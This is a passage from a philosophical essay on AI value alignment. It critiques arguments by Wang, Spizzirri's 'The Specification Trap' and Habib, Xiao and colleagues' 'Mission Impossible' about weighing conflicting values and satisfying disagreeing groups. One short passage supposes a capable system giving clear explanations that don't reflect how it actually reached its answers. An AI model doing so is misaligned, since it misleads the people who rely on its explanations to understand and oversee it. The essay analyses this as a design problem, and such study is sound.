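Asking a person also takes time. Wang points out that a car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be useless and probably dangerous. The car would have to pick for itself, which seems acceptable in many cases. But picking at random seems wrong when the choice is grave, as it was for Sartre's student. A person can resolve such a choice by rethinking what he cares about most. Wang believes that no current AI can independently revise its objectives in this way, and is unsure whether anyone should build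 one that can, because its new objectives might not be ours.

### Whether the weights come back

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that keeping several objectives only postpones the problem. A machine may compute a whole frontier of policies, but when it acts it has to choose one. Spizzirri sees three ways to do so:

1. It can use implicit weights, which brings back the common measure.
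2. It can choose arbitrarily, and then it can no longer claim to follow human values.
3. It can ask a person every time, which is too slow. A person's answer also shows only what that person chose, which may differ from what they ought to choose.

The first of these is not quite right, because some choices from a frontier don't correspond to any weights. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for honesty and kindness. None is at least as good as another on both values, so all three are on the frontier. With a weight of *w* on honesty and 1 − *w* on kindness, their totals are 10*w*, 10 − 10*w* and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so no weights select the balanced policy. But a machine that multiplies the scores would choose it, because its product is 16 and the others' are 0. Changing the units for honesty or kindness wouldn't change that choice.

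Spizzirri could correctly answer that multiplying also trades one value for another. Choosing from a frontier requires a rule that the separate scores don't supply. But that rule doesn't have to express honesty and kindness in a common unit, or be the only correct one.

The second claim depends on how much of the frontier the machine chooses from. A machine choosing from the whole frontier might pick at random between preventing the Holocaust and eating cake, which would be monstrous. But if it first discards every option that all the reasonable weightings reject, a person with the same values could choose any of the remaining options without making a mistake. Chang would object to choosing among them at random, but Raz would not. Over a series of choices, the machine would also need a safeguard such as Thornley's rule of never accepting an option worse than one it has turned down. Discarding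 options this way brings weights back, as Spizzirri predicts, though as a range.

Using a range of weightings also weakens the objection to asking people, since the machine would need to ask only when the weightings lead to different choices and the stakes are high. How often that happens has to be measured, and for some jobs it may still be too often. The point about what people ought to choose applies equally to humans, who can also rely only on their own and other people's judgements.

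Spizzirri starts from Berlin's claim that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, and infers that no consistent utility function can represent them completely. This inference also requires that some options can't be ranked against each other, which Berlin's examples make plausible but don't establish.

The more persuasive part of *The Specification Trap* concerns values that change. Spizzirri accepts writing values down, but thinks a specification becomes a trap when it stops responding to the life it governs. For example, people who trained a system to give clear explanations may have assumed that those explanations would also be faithful. A more capable system can give clear explanations that don't match how it reached its answer, and the original instruction leaves unclear which kind its designers wanted. The surgeon who changed her mind about what excellence meant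 is a similar case. Retraining a system on new preferences helps, but Spizzirri regards each round as a new snapshot that immediately starts to go out of date. A list of objectives would go out of date in the same way, so this is an argument against fixed values in any form and has little to do with their being one number.

### Groups that disagree

Habib, Xiao and colleagues argue in *Mission Impossible* (2026) that no language model can satisfy the moral views of every group. In their model, each group judges every action in a given context acceptable or unacceptable, and a universally aligned system takes only actions that all groups accept. Refusing to answer doesn't count as a solution. They infer that if two groups disagree about an action, no system can satisfy everyone.

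The proof needs a stronger assumption than the stated one. Suppose one group accepts actions *a* and *c*, and another accepts *b* and *c*. The groups disagree about *a* and *b*, but a system that always does *c* satisfies both groups. The conclusion holds only when no action is acceptable to every group, which surely happens in some cases but doesn't follow from disagreement alone.

Their other main result is that a compromise can fail everybody. Suppose each group gives its favourite action a score of 1 and every other group's favourite a score of 0.1, and is satisfied if the system's average score is at least 0.5. With two groups, a system that picks between the two favourites at random scores 0.55 with each, which satisfies both. With three groups, it scores (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.4 with each, which satisfies none of them. But the three groups' scores add up to 1.2 whichever favourite the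 system picks, so always picking the same group's favourite would also maximise the sum, and would satisfy that group. The reason for choosing at random is fairness.

Conflict within one person differs in this respect, because people don't owe fairness to their own values, such as honesty or kindness. *Mission Impossible* also assumes that each group has a settled verdict on every action, and a function with the values 1 and 0 can represent those verdicts. The theorem therefore can't rule out representing one person's values with such a function.

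Agreement between people also wouldn't remove the conflicts among each person's own values. Wang imagines that all ethics experts share the same values and are certain of them. They might still agree that these values don't fix exact weights, and that some choices are therefore hard. Giving a machine a single set of weights would then contradict their shared view.
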